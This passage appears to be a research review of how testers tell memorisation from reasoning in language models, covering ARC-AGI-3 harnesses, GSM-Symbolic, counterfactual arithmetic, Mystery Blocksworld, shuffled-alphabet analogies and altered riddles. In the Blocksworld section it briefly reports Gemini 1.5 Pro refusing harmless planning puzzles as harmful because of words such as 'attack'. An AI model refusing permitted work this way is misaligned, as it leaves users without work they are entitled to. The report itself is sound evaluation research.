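The ARC Prize Foundation wanted to measure the model's intelligence rather than the ingenuity of the people who build the software around it, called a harness. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes a test at Duke University that supports this concern. With a hand-crafted harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a game the harness's builders knew and 0% on an unfamiliar one. Using the same harness for every model also makes the models easier to compare. If each company supplies its own memory system, a difference in scores may come from the model or from that system, and outsiders cannot read the reasoning the system carries from move to move.

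OpenAI replies that using a generic harness is also a choice, and that it can handicap a model. The company trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, and its products run them that way. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. ARC Prize's policy is to test people and AI systems the same way as far as possible, and a harness that deletes a model's reasoning after each move fits that policy poorly. The common harness may also have treated companies unequally. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* raises the possibility that ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Anthropic's API already offered.

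François Chollet, who created the benchmark, responded by distinguishing general from special-purpose software. He accepts API settings that are open to all users and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3, but rejects harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark". He acknowledges "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but finds it tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost.

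The official standard score measures how well a model plays with the same minimal support as its rivals, while the official adapter score measures how well it plays with the memory features its maker provides. The adapter score is better evidence of whether a model can work out unfamiliar rules. A model may fail under the standard harness because of memory limits, whereas a general memory feature contains no knowledge of the games and so cannot by itself explain a success.

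When a harness supplies a method for solving the games, the score reflects both the model and the method. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. People devised this method, though it is not specific to any one game. With it, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 reached 99% on the public games. The team also reran every game that scored below 80, using a stronger model, and kept the higher result. The 99% therefore includes some second attempts, which could only raise the score and which an official single run would not allow.

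## Experiments that change the numbers or wording of known problems

A tester can look for stored answers by changing the names, numbers or wording of a well-known problem, keeping the solution method the same, and measuring how far accuracy falls. The pump puzzle with a 27-litre tank follows this design. The method for the snail puzzle still solves it, but a stored answer of "day 4" is now wrong.

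### From a word problem to a template

Rewriting by hand produces one new version at a time, so researchers turn a problem into a template that a program can fill in repeatedly. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, built templates from 100 questions in GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. In one question, someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings, and then buys a tube of bouncy balls that brings the total to 62 toys. The question asks how many balls the tube contained, and the answer is 14. Making the template takes four steps:

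1. Replace the names and numbers with variables. Here *x*, *y* and *z* are the numbers of blocks, animals and rings, and *T* is the total.
2. Give each variable a range. The blocks, animals and rings can each number from 5 to 100, and the total can be from 100 to 500.
3. Write the answer as a formula, *T* − *x* − *y* − *z*, and add any conditions that a sensible question has to meet. In this template the answer must lie between 85 and 200. A common condition in other templates is that a division comes out whole.
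4. Draw random values, discard any set that breaks a condition, and put the rest into the text.

If the program draws 40, 25, 60 and 250, the new answer is 125.

Mirzadeh and colleagues made 50 versions of each question, 5,000 in all. A program checked that the original numbers still produced the original answer, and people read ten random versions of each template. They also reread any question that fewer than two models solved.

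### GSM-Symbolic's results in 2024

The team tested 21 open models, each with at most 27 billion weights, and four models from OpenAI. Each prompt contained eight worked examples and asked the model to think step by step.

| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
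| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the names and numbers in the questions lowered some models' scores by several points but barely affected others. Changing only the names had less effect than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that the models were copying reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning.

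The last column comes from a variant that adds to each question a clause that sounds relevant but does not affect the answer. In one example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Showing models eight solved versions of the same question, all without the extra clause, made little difference to some, but a few weaker ones improved a great deal.

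### The statistical dispute

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) argued in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts) that chance could explain much of the variation in scores across the 50 versions of the test, which Mirzadeh and colleagues had stressed. Gemma 2 9B's best and worst scores were more than 12 points apart. But if a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 questions, its score has a standard deviation of 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores would typically differ by about 18 points through chance alone.

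Ivanova and colleagues tested whether each model's accuracy changed on the new versions. Three did significantly worse, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. The test was not very sensitive because the researchers had only overall scores and could not match each question with its variants. When they analyzed seven models from different families together, they found weak evidence of a general decline.

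They also noticed that the template for the toy question cannot produce the original question, which had a total of 62 and an answer of 14. The template requires a total of at least 100 and an answer of at least 85, and larger numbers lead to more arithmetic slips. For Phi-3.5-mini, they estimated an 82.1% chance of getting all three sums right with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges closer to the original. If other templates are similar, this 4.5-point difference could account for most of the model's 5.9-point drop on the whole test. For Llama 3 8B, the estimated difference was under 1 point.

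Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) had the question-level data that the first critics lacked. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, they reran 20 of the open models and analysed the results with a statistical method that allows for some templates being harder than others. Only 8 models changed significantly. The new questions contained larger numbers overall, and allowing for this made the change non-significant in 4 of the 8. One model, Phi-2, no longer showed a significant fall when it could write a short program and leave the calculation to a computer, which points to weak arithmetic. They could find no explanation except learned patterns for two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral. The other 12 models may still have got slightly worse, since a test on 100 templates can easily miss a small fall.

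In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions, but reject those assumptions. The critics treat each answer as a weighted coin toss, while Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that someone who truly understands a school maths problem should solve it every time, whatever names it contains. Gemma 2 9B failed some renamed versions of questions it had solved, and larger numbers cannot explain those failures because the numbers had not changed. However, a model that occasionally misreads a question would be inconsistent in the same way without having memorised anything.

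In their other reply, they checked the arithmetic in the equations that Gemma 2 9B wrote in its answers and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. If a problem takes four equations, that difference would lower accuracy by about 2 points, but the model's accuracy fell by 8. Two different analyses therefore suggest that larger numbers were not the main cause of this model's drop.

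### Irrelevant sentences and newer models

Ivanova and colleagues found that the irrelevant clause caused statistically significant falls in accuracy for every model, so chance does not explain the falls, though ambiguity might explain many of them. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a March 2026 rerun on three models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and the older GPT-4o. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had never released the questions with irrelevant clauses, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new ones. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each clause was irrelevant.

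Only 117 of the 945 questions passed. One that passed included a discount for buying 50 or more of an item, when the customer was buying fewer. One that failed included a review in which officials confirmed three of a basketball player's baskets as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could easily change the total. Accuracy fell about as much as in 2024 on all 945 questions, but by only 0 to 2 points on the 117 that passed, which is indistinguishable from no change.

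GPT-4o lost 32 points in the original experiment and at most 2 on the filtered questions, so the difference must come largely from the questions rather than from progress between models. However, the filter may have left questions that were too easy. A clause that one language model confidently classifies as irrelevant is probably easy for others to ignore, and a second judge, Claude Opus, would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. Some of the original examples are also unambiguous. For instance, a question about what Liam should pay now includes the fact that prices were 10% lower last year, and o1-preview wrongly subtracted 10%.

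*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) used the same 100 GSM8K questions but kept the numbers and changed the text around them. The scores below for altered questions give more weight to versions with larger changes.

| Model | Original questions | Reworded | Irrelevant sentences added |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 97% |
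| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 92% | 95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 89% | 87% | 68% |

The scores of the two models from 2025 hardly changed, while GPT-4o-mini, from 2024, still lost about 20 points to irrelevant sentences. When a question rested on an impossible premise, all three models pointed out the problem only 7% to 8% of the time and otherwise mostly calculated an answer. The prompt asked for a number, which may have discouraged them from objecting, but with the same prompt they flagged missing information more than 90% of the time.

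### The reasoning gap

Some researchers express the fall as a fraction of the original score. In *Functional Benchmarks for Robust Evaluation of Reasoning Performance, and the Reasoning Gap*, Srivastava, M B and colleagues (2024) rewrote problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition questions, as short programs. One problem is to find the probability that the two Es are not adjacent after the letters of SIXTEEN are shuffled. The answer is 5/7. For any string of *n* letters with exactly two Es, it is (*n* − 2)/*n*, so a program can generate a new string and calculate the answer.

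A model's static accuracy is its score on the original questions. Its functional accuracy is the share of problems for which it solves the original and all three regenerated versions. The reasoning gap is

$$\text{reasoning gap} = \frac{\text{static accuracy} - \text{functional accuracy}}{\text{static accuracy}}$$

GPT-4 solved 1,299 of the 5,000 originals (25.98%) and met the stricter standard on 541 (10.82%), so its gap was

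$$\frac{25.98 - 10.82}{25.98} \approx 58.35\%$$

This was the smallest gap of any model in the study. The largest was 80.31%.

Srivastava and colleagues interpret a gap of 0 as true reasoning and a gap of 100% as full memorisation. But their strict standard, which requires a model to solve every version of a problem, can produce a large gap without any memorisation. If a model's general method works 80% of the time, independently on each version, it will solve all three further versions only 51% of the time, which gives a gap of 49%.

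Random slips probably do not explain most of the measured gap, however. They would make it grow from 20% with one regenerated version to 49% with three, but the real gap was already close to its final size with one, so the models were failing consistently. This may be partly because the prompts did not ask for step-by-step working, and unfamiliar numbers are harder to handle without it. Srivastava and colleagues expected better prompts to shrink the gap. But GPT-4's 541 successes include 239 problems that the team could not vary and so counted automatically. Without them, its gap would be about 72%.

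Some answers also matched mistakes in the benchmark's answer key. For the equation √(3*x* + 6) = *x* + 2, the key lists only *x* = 1, though *x* = −2 is also a solution. Repeating the key's mistake is a more direct sign of memorisation than a fall in accuracy, although a careless solver could also miss −2.

A year later, *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found smaller gaps in newer models. Annotators wrote two variants of each of 279 of the hardest MATH problems. The original solution method still works on the simple variant but fails on the hard one because of a small edit. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 94.3% on the originals, 95.0% on the simple variants and 78.5% on the hard ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.5%, 58.4% and 38.7%.

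The hard variants require more advanced mathematics, so lower scores on them do not by themselves show memorisation. The models' mistakes are better evidence of it. One original problem is to find the probability that three people picked at random from ten around a table sit in a row, which is 1/12. In the hard variant, the three speak in turn and each speaker must sit next to the previous one, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12. Huang and colleagues read 20 errors and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's, though percentages from so few errors are rough.

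### Memorisation when the training set is known

All these studies rely on guesses about what the models saw in training. In *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) avoided this by fine-tuning models (training them further) on knights-and-knaves puzzles. In these puzzles, knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the solver has to work out who is which from what everyone says. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and, through OpenAI's API, GPT-4o-mini, usually on 1,000 puzzles with a given number of people.

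The team then changed one statement, or part of one, in each training puzzle so that the solution changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. Their memorisation score combines accuracy on the unchanged puzzles with consistency, the share of solved puzzles that the model still solves after the change:

$$\text{memorisation score} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{consistency})$$

Suppose a model solves 90 of 100 training puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the change. Its accuracy is 0.9 and its consistency is 40/90, so its score is 0.5, which is the share of all the puzzles that it solved only in their original form. The fine-tuned models scored about 0.5 on training puzzles with eight people. They scored lower when the team changed only the wording.

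As the models memorised more training puzzles, they also got better at puzzles they had not seen. GPT-4o-mini solved almost no eight-person puzzles before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 10,000 of them, with answers but no explanations, it solved 52% of new ones. There are about 10<sup>24</sup> possible eight-person puzzles, so it could not have memorised them all. Fine-tuning on puzzles of one size also generally improved accuracy on other sizes.

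The memorisation score can rise while a model becomes more consistent, because it also rises with accuracy. If a model's accuracy on its training puzzles rises from 20% to 95% and its consistency from 20% to 50%, its score rises from 0.16 to about 0.48. A high score therefore shows that many of a model's correct answers are fragile, but not that the model lacks a general method.

Xie and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on puzzles whose answers were all wrong, and it still improved on new puzzles. Most of the wrong answers identified some people correctly, which may have been enough for the model to learn from. GPT-4o-mini did not improve when every answer was wrong, but it did when at least half were right.

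### Replacing the right option with "none of the others"

Most of the methods above need problems with numbers or formal rules. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) devised a change that works for multiple-choice questions on many subjects. They replaced the correct option with "None of the other answers", which then became the correct answer. A model can no longer succeed by picking the option it associates with the question.

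The experiment used MMLU, a public benchmark covering 57 subjects, and a private set of Spanish university entrance questions, both in English and Spanish. Accuracy fell by between 10% and 93% of its original value, depending on the model and the question set. DeepSeek-R1-70B had the smallest relative drop, from 60% to 54% on the private questions in English. Leniachat-Gemma-2B, a small model, had the largest, from 40% to 3%. On MMLU in English, o3-mini fell from 89% to 65% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86% to 40%.

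The change probably makes the questions harder even for a solver that has memorised nothing. A solver that recognises the right answer to the original question can stop there, but in the altered version it has to reject every other option. If it has an independent 90% chance of rejecting each of three wrong options, it has a 73% chance of rejecting all three. That is close to the 77% that o3-mini scored on the private questions in English, down from 92% before the change.

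Some models also seem to avoid the new option. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 9% on the altered MMLU questions in English, well below the 25% expected from guessing. Sánchez Salido and colleagues suggest that models have learned from ordinary exams that "none of the others" is rarely correct. That pattern concerns the format of exams and is little evidence of whether a model had memorised a particular question. Giving the altered questions to students would help show how much of the fall in scores comes from added difficulty.

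The private questions are a partial control, because the models are unlikely to have seen them. Accuracy fell by an average of 57% on MMLU and 50% on the private set, so memorized questions can explain only a small part of the fall. Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Reasoning*, again report larger falls on the public benchmark. They also found that accuracy fell much less for models trained to reason, and that a model's size was a poor predictor of how much its accuracy would fall.

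### What a fall shows, and what its absence shows

A fall in accuracy shows that a model's success depends on something besides the solution method. As with the pump puzzle, the wrong answers help show whether the model is repeating a stored answer or tends to make mistakes.

If accuracy holds steady when the correct answers change, the model is not repeating the old answers, but it may still be using a memorised method such as the snail formula. It may also have been trained on the altered questions, since the main GSM-Symbolic set is public. Newly written problems reduce this risk.

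A test can also fail to detect a small fall in accuracy. Suppose a tester runs 100 matched pairs once each, and the model fails the changed version of five problems it had solved but solves none it had failed. If the change had no real effect, a split that uneven would still occur 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

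## Experiments that change the rules or remove the trick

Changing a rule can make a memorized method fail, not only a memorized answer. If the pump is off every third day, for example, the correct answer is day 8, but the snail formula still gives day 4. A model that recalls the formula should therefore answer day 4, while one that reasons from the changed rule should answer day 8.

A tester can treat that mistake as evidence of recitation. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model that understands the new rule but sometimes slips gives the old answer in 5% of its wrong replies, while a model that recites gives it in 80%. Each wrong reply of "day 4", the old answer, then favours recitation by 16 to 1. A fall in accuracy alone would be weaker evidence, because a harder puzzle also lowers accuracy.

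### Addition in base 9

A counterfactual task is a familiar task under a changed rule. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, tested GPT-4 and three other models on 11 of them. In one, the models added two-digit numbers in base 9, which has only the digits 0 to 8 and carries at nine instead of ten. To add 27 and 62:

1. In the ones column, 7 + 2 makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
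2. In the next column, 2 + 6 + 1 also makes nine, so write 0 and carry 1.
3. The carried 1 goes in front, and the answer is 100.

Converting to base 10 confirms this. In base 9, 27 is 2 × 9 + 7 = 25 and 62 is 6 × 9 + 2 = 56. Their sum is 81, or 9 × 9, which is written as 100 in base 9. Someone who adds in base 10 out of habit will answer 89, which isn't a valid base-9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

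Some sums look the same in both systems, such as 12 + 13 = 25. Wu and colleagues left these out, so the habitual answer was always wrong.

To check comprehension, the team separately asked which number follows a given one. In base 9, 20 follows 18, and a model still counting in base 10 will say 19. The team also asked about numbers ending in 0, so that a model could not pass by carrying every time.

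GPT-4 had these results on 1,000 sums in each base:

| Base | Answer only | Step by step | Step by step, after 16 worked examples | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 82.3% | 60.2% | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| 9 | 23.4% | 38.6% | 88.4% | 90.0% |
| 11 | 38.4% | 56.5% | 86.9% | 91.0% |
| 16 | 63.0% | 74.0% | 88.7% | 100.0% |

GPT-4 solved 23% of the sums in base 9, but it would have solved about 90% if misreading the rule had been its only problem. Claude 1.3 passed the check only 47.5% of the time, so its score of 0.2% on the sums is weaker evidence about its ability to add.

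GPT-4 did far better in base 8 than in base 9, which the difficulty of longer sums can't explain. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 9 is arguably harder than base 10 because the sums have more digits on average, but by the same argument base 8 should be harder still. Bases 8 and 16 appear more often in text than 9 and 11 because programmers use them. A general carrying procedure would not depend on how common a base is, so this pattern suggests that GPT-4's accuracy depends on its training data.

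The worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy in base 9 from 39% to 88%, which suggests that the model already had much of the necessary ability but that the plain prompt did not bring it out. The improvement was levelling off by 16 examples, and Wu and colleagues doubt that more would close the gap. They conclude that reasoning and reciting can coexist in one model.

### What the old rule predicts

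The other tasks show why testers should calculate the score a model would get by recitation. In one, Wu and colleagues swapped the knights and bishops in the starting position of a chess game and asked GPT-4 whether a four-move opening was legal. GPT-4 always gave the new starting squares correctly, but its accuracy fell from 88% in ordinary chess to 54% after the swap. Half of the 400 openings were legal only in ordinary chess and half only in the altered game, so the swap reversed every correct answer. If GPT-4 had kept to the ordinary rules, it would have scored about 12%, so its score of 54% looks more like guessing than recitation.

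Results on a task about compass directions fit recitation better. GPT-4 had to place three objects in a room, given the coordinates that stood for north, south, east and west. When the prompt rotated the directions by 180 degrees, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 98% to 9%, below the 17% expected from guessing, although it could state the new directions correctly. The accuracy of Google's PaLM-2 rose from 84% to 91%, so the rotation did not make the task harder for every model.

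Some altered tasks can be solved by converting them back to the familiar version. A model that has memorised a logic problem about dogs can solve the same problem about headphones by swapping the words back. Similarly, a model can do arithmetic in another base by converting the numbers to base 10. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reuses the addition prompt and prints some replies to 66 + 50 in base 7. One model converted the numbers to 48 and 35 in base 10, added them to get 83 and converted the total back to 146. The answer is correct, but the model did the addition in base 10, so a correct answer in base 7 does not show that a model can carry at seven.

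The 2023 scores come from models that are now several generations old. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested OpenAI's o1 for habits that come from training on next-word prediction. The model did much better than earlier ones on many of the tests but showed the same kinds of pattern. More recently, GPT-6 Astra has worked out the unexplained rules of the ARC-AGI-3 games, so it is no longer plausible that the best models are generally unable to follow unfamiliar rules.

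### Planning with renamed actions

Blocksworld is a standard problem in AI planning. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on one another, and the solver must list the moves that produce a required arrangement. Only one block can move at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. Mystery Blocksworld keeps these rules but gives the actions misleading names. Picking up a block becomes "attack", putting it down becomes "succumb" and stacking it on another becomes "overcome". Another version uses random strings of characters as the names.

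Each problem's solution has the same structure whatever names are used. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second on each.

*On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (February 2023) reported the first results, for models of the GPT-3 generation. These models solved almost none of the renamed problems, but they had also solved few of the plain ones, so their scores could not fall much. The effect was clearer in GPT-4. Misleading names cut its success rate from 34.3% to 4.3%, according to a later paper with the same main title (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023). *PlanBench* (2022), which describes the benchmark these problems come from, attributes GPT-4's success on the plain version mainly to pattern matching.

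Reasoning models did much better. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested a preview version of o1 within about a week of its release.

| Model | Plain Blocksworld | Misleading names | Random names |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT-3 | 6.8% | 2.3% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.3% | 4.3% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% | 37.3% |

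The prompts for the first two models included one worked example, and those for the other two included none. With an example, Llama 3.1 did better on the renamed problems but still solved only 3.5% of them.

o1-preview solved more than a third of the problems with random names, which rules out pure recitation of familiar plans, but the wording still affected its performance a great deal. It is unclear how much of the remaining gap comes from the names alone, because the version with random names also replaced plain English with a formal planning language. The preview model also seemed to have a limit on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its scores on problems that needed more reasoning.

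Misleading names can cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer the Mystery Blocksworld problems, which it classified as harmful, perhaps because of words such as "attack" and "pain".

Valmeekam and colleagues put a translation of the new names in the prompt, but GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about a third in plain Blocksworld. The translation should have helped if the model's only difficulty were recognising the familiar problem. GPT-4 had the information it needed to return to plain Blocksworld, but it could not reliably both use that information and plan.

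*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a more direct sign of carry-over. Researchers trained a model on planning problems and then gave it versions with the names changed. The model tended to ignore the new description and produce actions from the original, such as "put down object 1", although neither version contained an "object 1".

The renamed version has no human benchmark. Valmeekam and colleagues tested people on the plain version, and people did substantially better than the models. People, like the models, might lose track of a plan in which they had to "succumb" one object and "overcome" another.

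Beyer and Reed (2025) later applied the idea to two well-known grid puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match items to positions. Their benchmark includes disguised versions of both, along with new puzzles in 42 sizes and 12 levels of difficulty, so a tester can see whether a model that fails a disguised puzzle can solve comparable new ones.

### Analogies in a shuffled alphabet

If *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, what should *i j k l* change to? The usual answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2023), in *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, reported that GPT-3 matched or outperformed college students on several kinds of analogy, including this one.

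Hodel and West (2023) and Lewis and Mitchell (2024) replied that GPT-3 might depend on familiar material, and tested this by shuffling the alphabet. Suppose the prompt gives an alphabet that begins *m d t a r k f o*. If *m d t a* changes to *m d t r*, then *d t a r* should change to *d t a k*. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer *d t a s*. In both critiques, people still did well on the altered problems, while the GPT models did much worse.

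Webb, Holyoak and Lu responded that the shuffled versions also test counting. Some problems require finding the letter two places after a given one. A model may be able to do this in the ordinary alphabet without counting, but in a shuffled alphabet it has to find the given letter in a list and count from there, which language models of that time did badly. GPT-4 solved the altered problems when it could write and run code to do the counting.

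This defence supports the claim that GPT-4 could find the analogy, because GPT-4 succeeded once it had help with counting. It doesn't show that GPT-4 could solve the whole problem unaided, as people did. Finding a letter's place in a new order is also part of what the critics meant by following an unfamiliar rule.

### The Riddle Riddle

Fascendini and colleagues removed the trick from 30 riddles they collected from the internet, changing a few words in each so that a literal answer would do. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, which is simply the next day. Another riddle is "What has keys but can't open locks?" The answer is a piano. In the altered version the keys can open locks, so the answer could be a locksmith or anyone else with keys.

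The nine models answered each question ten times, giving 5,400 replies. The prompt asked for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the replies and classified each as inventive (looking for a trick) or literal. A person checked 240 of the replies and agreed closely with Claude's marks.

The team also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University. Each answered three riddles and three altered ones on paper, with no time limit.

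Models answered 84.9% of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7% of the altered ones, whereas people did better on the altered riddles (80.5%) than on the real ones (50.5%). Of the models' wrong answers to altered riddles, 90.8% involved looking for a trick. This is much better evidence of carry-over than the fall in accuracy, because carelessness alone would produce a wider range of mistakes.

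In the recall check, models tried to continue each real riddle from its first 40%. In the table, "recalled" is the share of the 30 riddles that a model reproduced almost word for word.

| Model | Recalled | Real riddles correct | Altered riddles correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 43% | 97.7% | 34.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43% | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 30% | 78.0% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 94.3% | 47.0% |
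| GPT-5.4 | 30% | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 27% | 89.3% | 46.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 74.8% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 73.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 3% | 73.5% | 50.7% |

The three models that recalled the fewest riddles did worst on the real ones but better than most on the altered ones. The same pattern holds for individual riddles. When a model reproduced a riddle one standard deviation more closely, its odds of solving that riddle were multiplied by 1.43 and its odds of solving the altered version by 0.76. A 50% chance of success would therefore rise to 59% for the real riddle and fall to 43% for the altered one. General ability can't easily explain this, because a more able model should do better on both versions.

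Gemini 3.1 Pro, the exception, recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6 but still solved 86% of the altered versions, so memorising a riddle evidently doesn't force a model to repeat the original answer.

No model had extended reasoning switched on. The team disabled it only for Qwen3.5, whose replies kept timing out, and left the other models at their default settings. A model that could first write several paragraphs of reasoning might notice that the cowboy leaves on Monday. The 5,400 replies come from only 30 pairs of riddles, so another set of pairs could give a noticeably different average.

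### Questions built to trigger a known answer

The altered riddles are adversarial questions, written to provoke a particular mistake. Other researchers have done the same with famous logic puzzles by making them trivial. In the pump puzzle, a tester could say that nothing leaks out at night. The tank would then hold 5, 10 and 15 litres after successive days, so it would fill on day 3. A solver who answered day 4 would probably be repeating the published solution.

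*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) reports that models did very well on original puzzles but tended to fail the trivial versions, with mistakes that reflected the originals. The researchers also checked that the models could solve differently described problems that needed the same logic. A lack of logical ability therefore does not explain the failures, and the familiar wording seems to have interfered.

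Adversarial questions can show whether a weakness exists, but they are a poor measure of how often it matters. The failure rate depends on which puzzles the writer chose and how closely the new versions resemble the originals. Few ordinary questions are near-copies of famous riddles, so a score of 50.7% on altered riddles does not mean that models misread half of all ordinary questions.

### The reduction ladder

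Comparing a famous puzzle with one altered version gives a tester only two data points. *Beyond Memorization* (Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund, 2026) introduces a "reduction ladder", a series of versions that move step by step away from the puzzle's well-known form. The paper defines a reduction as a function *f* that turns a new problem *x* into a known problem *f*(*x*). Memorisation is the special case *f*(*x*) = *x*, where the solver already knows the exact problem. A model that reasons from the facts in each puzzle should be about equally accurate on every version, while one that relies on reduction should become less accurate as the familiar problem gets harder to recognise or less applicable.

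They used epistemic puzzles, which require the solver to reason about what other people know. In the best-known one, some children have muddy foreheads. Each child can see everyone else's forehead but not their own. Their father announces that at least one of them has a muddy forehead, then repeatedly asks each child whether they know if their own is muddy.

Suppose that two children are muddy. Each sees one other muddy child, so neither can answer in the first round. A child who was the only muddy one would have seen nobody else muddy and answered at once. When nobody does, the two muddy children realise that there must be two, and both know in the second round. More generally, if *k* children are muddy and the father says that at least *q* are, the muddy children first know in round

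$$k - q + 1$$

and the clean ones know a round later. A solver who remembers this pattern does not have to think about what any child knows.

The ladder has three rungs:

1. The classic puzzle, with ten children.
2. The same puzzle about gymnasts, each of whom knows who else has reached an Olympic final. When the correct answer is that the gymnast in question did not qualify, the puzzle uses the name of a famous one, so the model has to go against what it knows.
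3. A version in which each gymnast knows the results of only a random selection of the others. The announcement now gives a maximum number of finalists instead of a minimum.

The team tested eight models and excluded some that did no better than a fixed answer even on the classic puzzle. They also read 100 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's chains of thought from each rung and noted how often the model treated the puzzle as a version of a known one.

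| Rung | Puzzles | Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy | Treated as a known puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classic puzzle | 1,320 | 97.6% | 62% |
| New story | 1,320 | 96.7% | 54% |
| Partial views | 374 | 66.8% | 15% |

The second rung shows how much models had improved. Gemini 2.5 Pro lost less than a point when the entire story changed. Two years earlier, the Bank for International Settlements paper *Testing the cognitive limits of large language models* (2024) described a model that solved a puzzle about other people's knowledge perfectly in its original wording but did badly when incidental details changed.

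Gabay and colleagues interpret the drop in performance on the third rung as evidence that Gemini had solved the lower rungs largely by reduction. But even a model that reasoned properly on every rung would probably make more mistakes on the third, because it takes much more work. With partial views there is no short formula, so the solver has to track every arrangement that fits the announcement. If at most two of ten gymnasts qualified, there are 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 such arrangements to compare with what each gymnast can see.

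A revised version of the experiment separates the two explanations better. It combines famous and new stories with full and partial views, so a tester can change the story without changing the difficulty. The tester also asks only about the first round in which the answer can be known. In the original experiment, a model could often find the answer in the earlier replies in the prompt, which may have raised the scores on the lower rungs.

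With full views, GPT-5 had a perfect macro F1 score of 1.00 on both famous and new stories. With partial views, it scored 0.34 on the famous stories and 0.56 on the new ones. Macro F1 combines the model's accuracy on "yes" and "no" cases and runs from 0 to 1. Both sets of partial-view puzzles use the same logic, so the extra work that partial views require can't explain why GPT-5 did worse on the famous stories. The famous stories probably led it towards the standard solution, which no longer applied.

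Results from the other models were mixed. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed a smaller difference in the same direction (0.50 against 0.60), and the reasoning version of Qwen 3 showed almost none (0.58 against 0.61). GPT-5-nano did better on the famous stories. All four models did far worse with partial views than with full ones, whatever the story, so most of the drop on the third rung comes from something other than familiar wording. The cause could be the extra work or the loss of the formula, but the experiment doesn't separate the two.

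### Typing errors, harder rules and double answers

A model that gives the old answer may have assumed that the question contained a mistake. A person who gets a near-copy of a famous riddle can reasonably suspect that the sender misremembered it, especially if the new version seems too easy to be worth asking. This explanation is plausible for the altered riddles, which give no sign that the change is deliberate, but hardly for addition in base 9 or the shuffled alphabets, because those prompts state the new rule.

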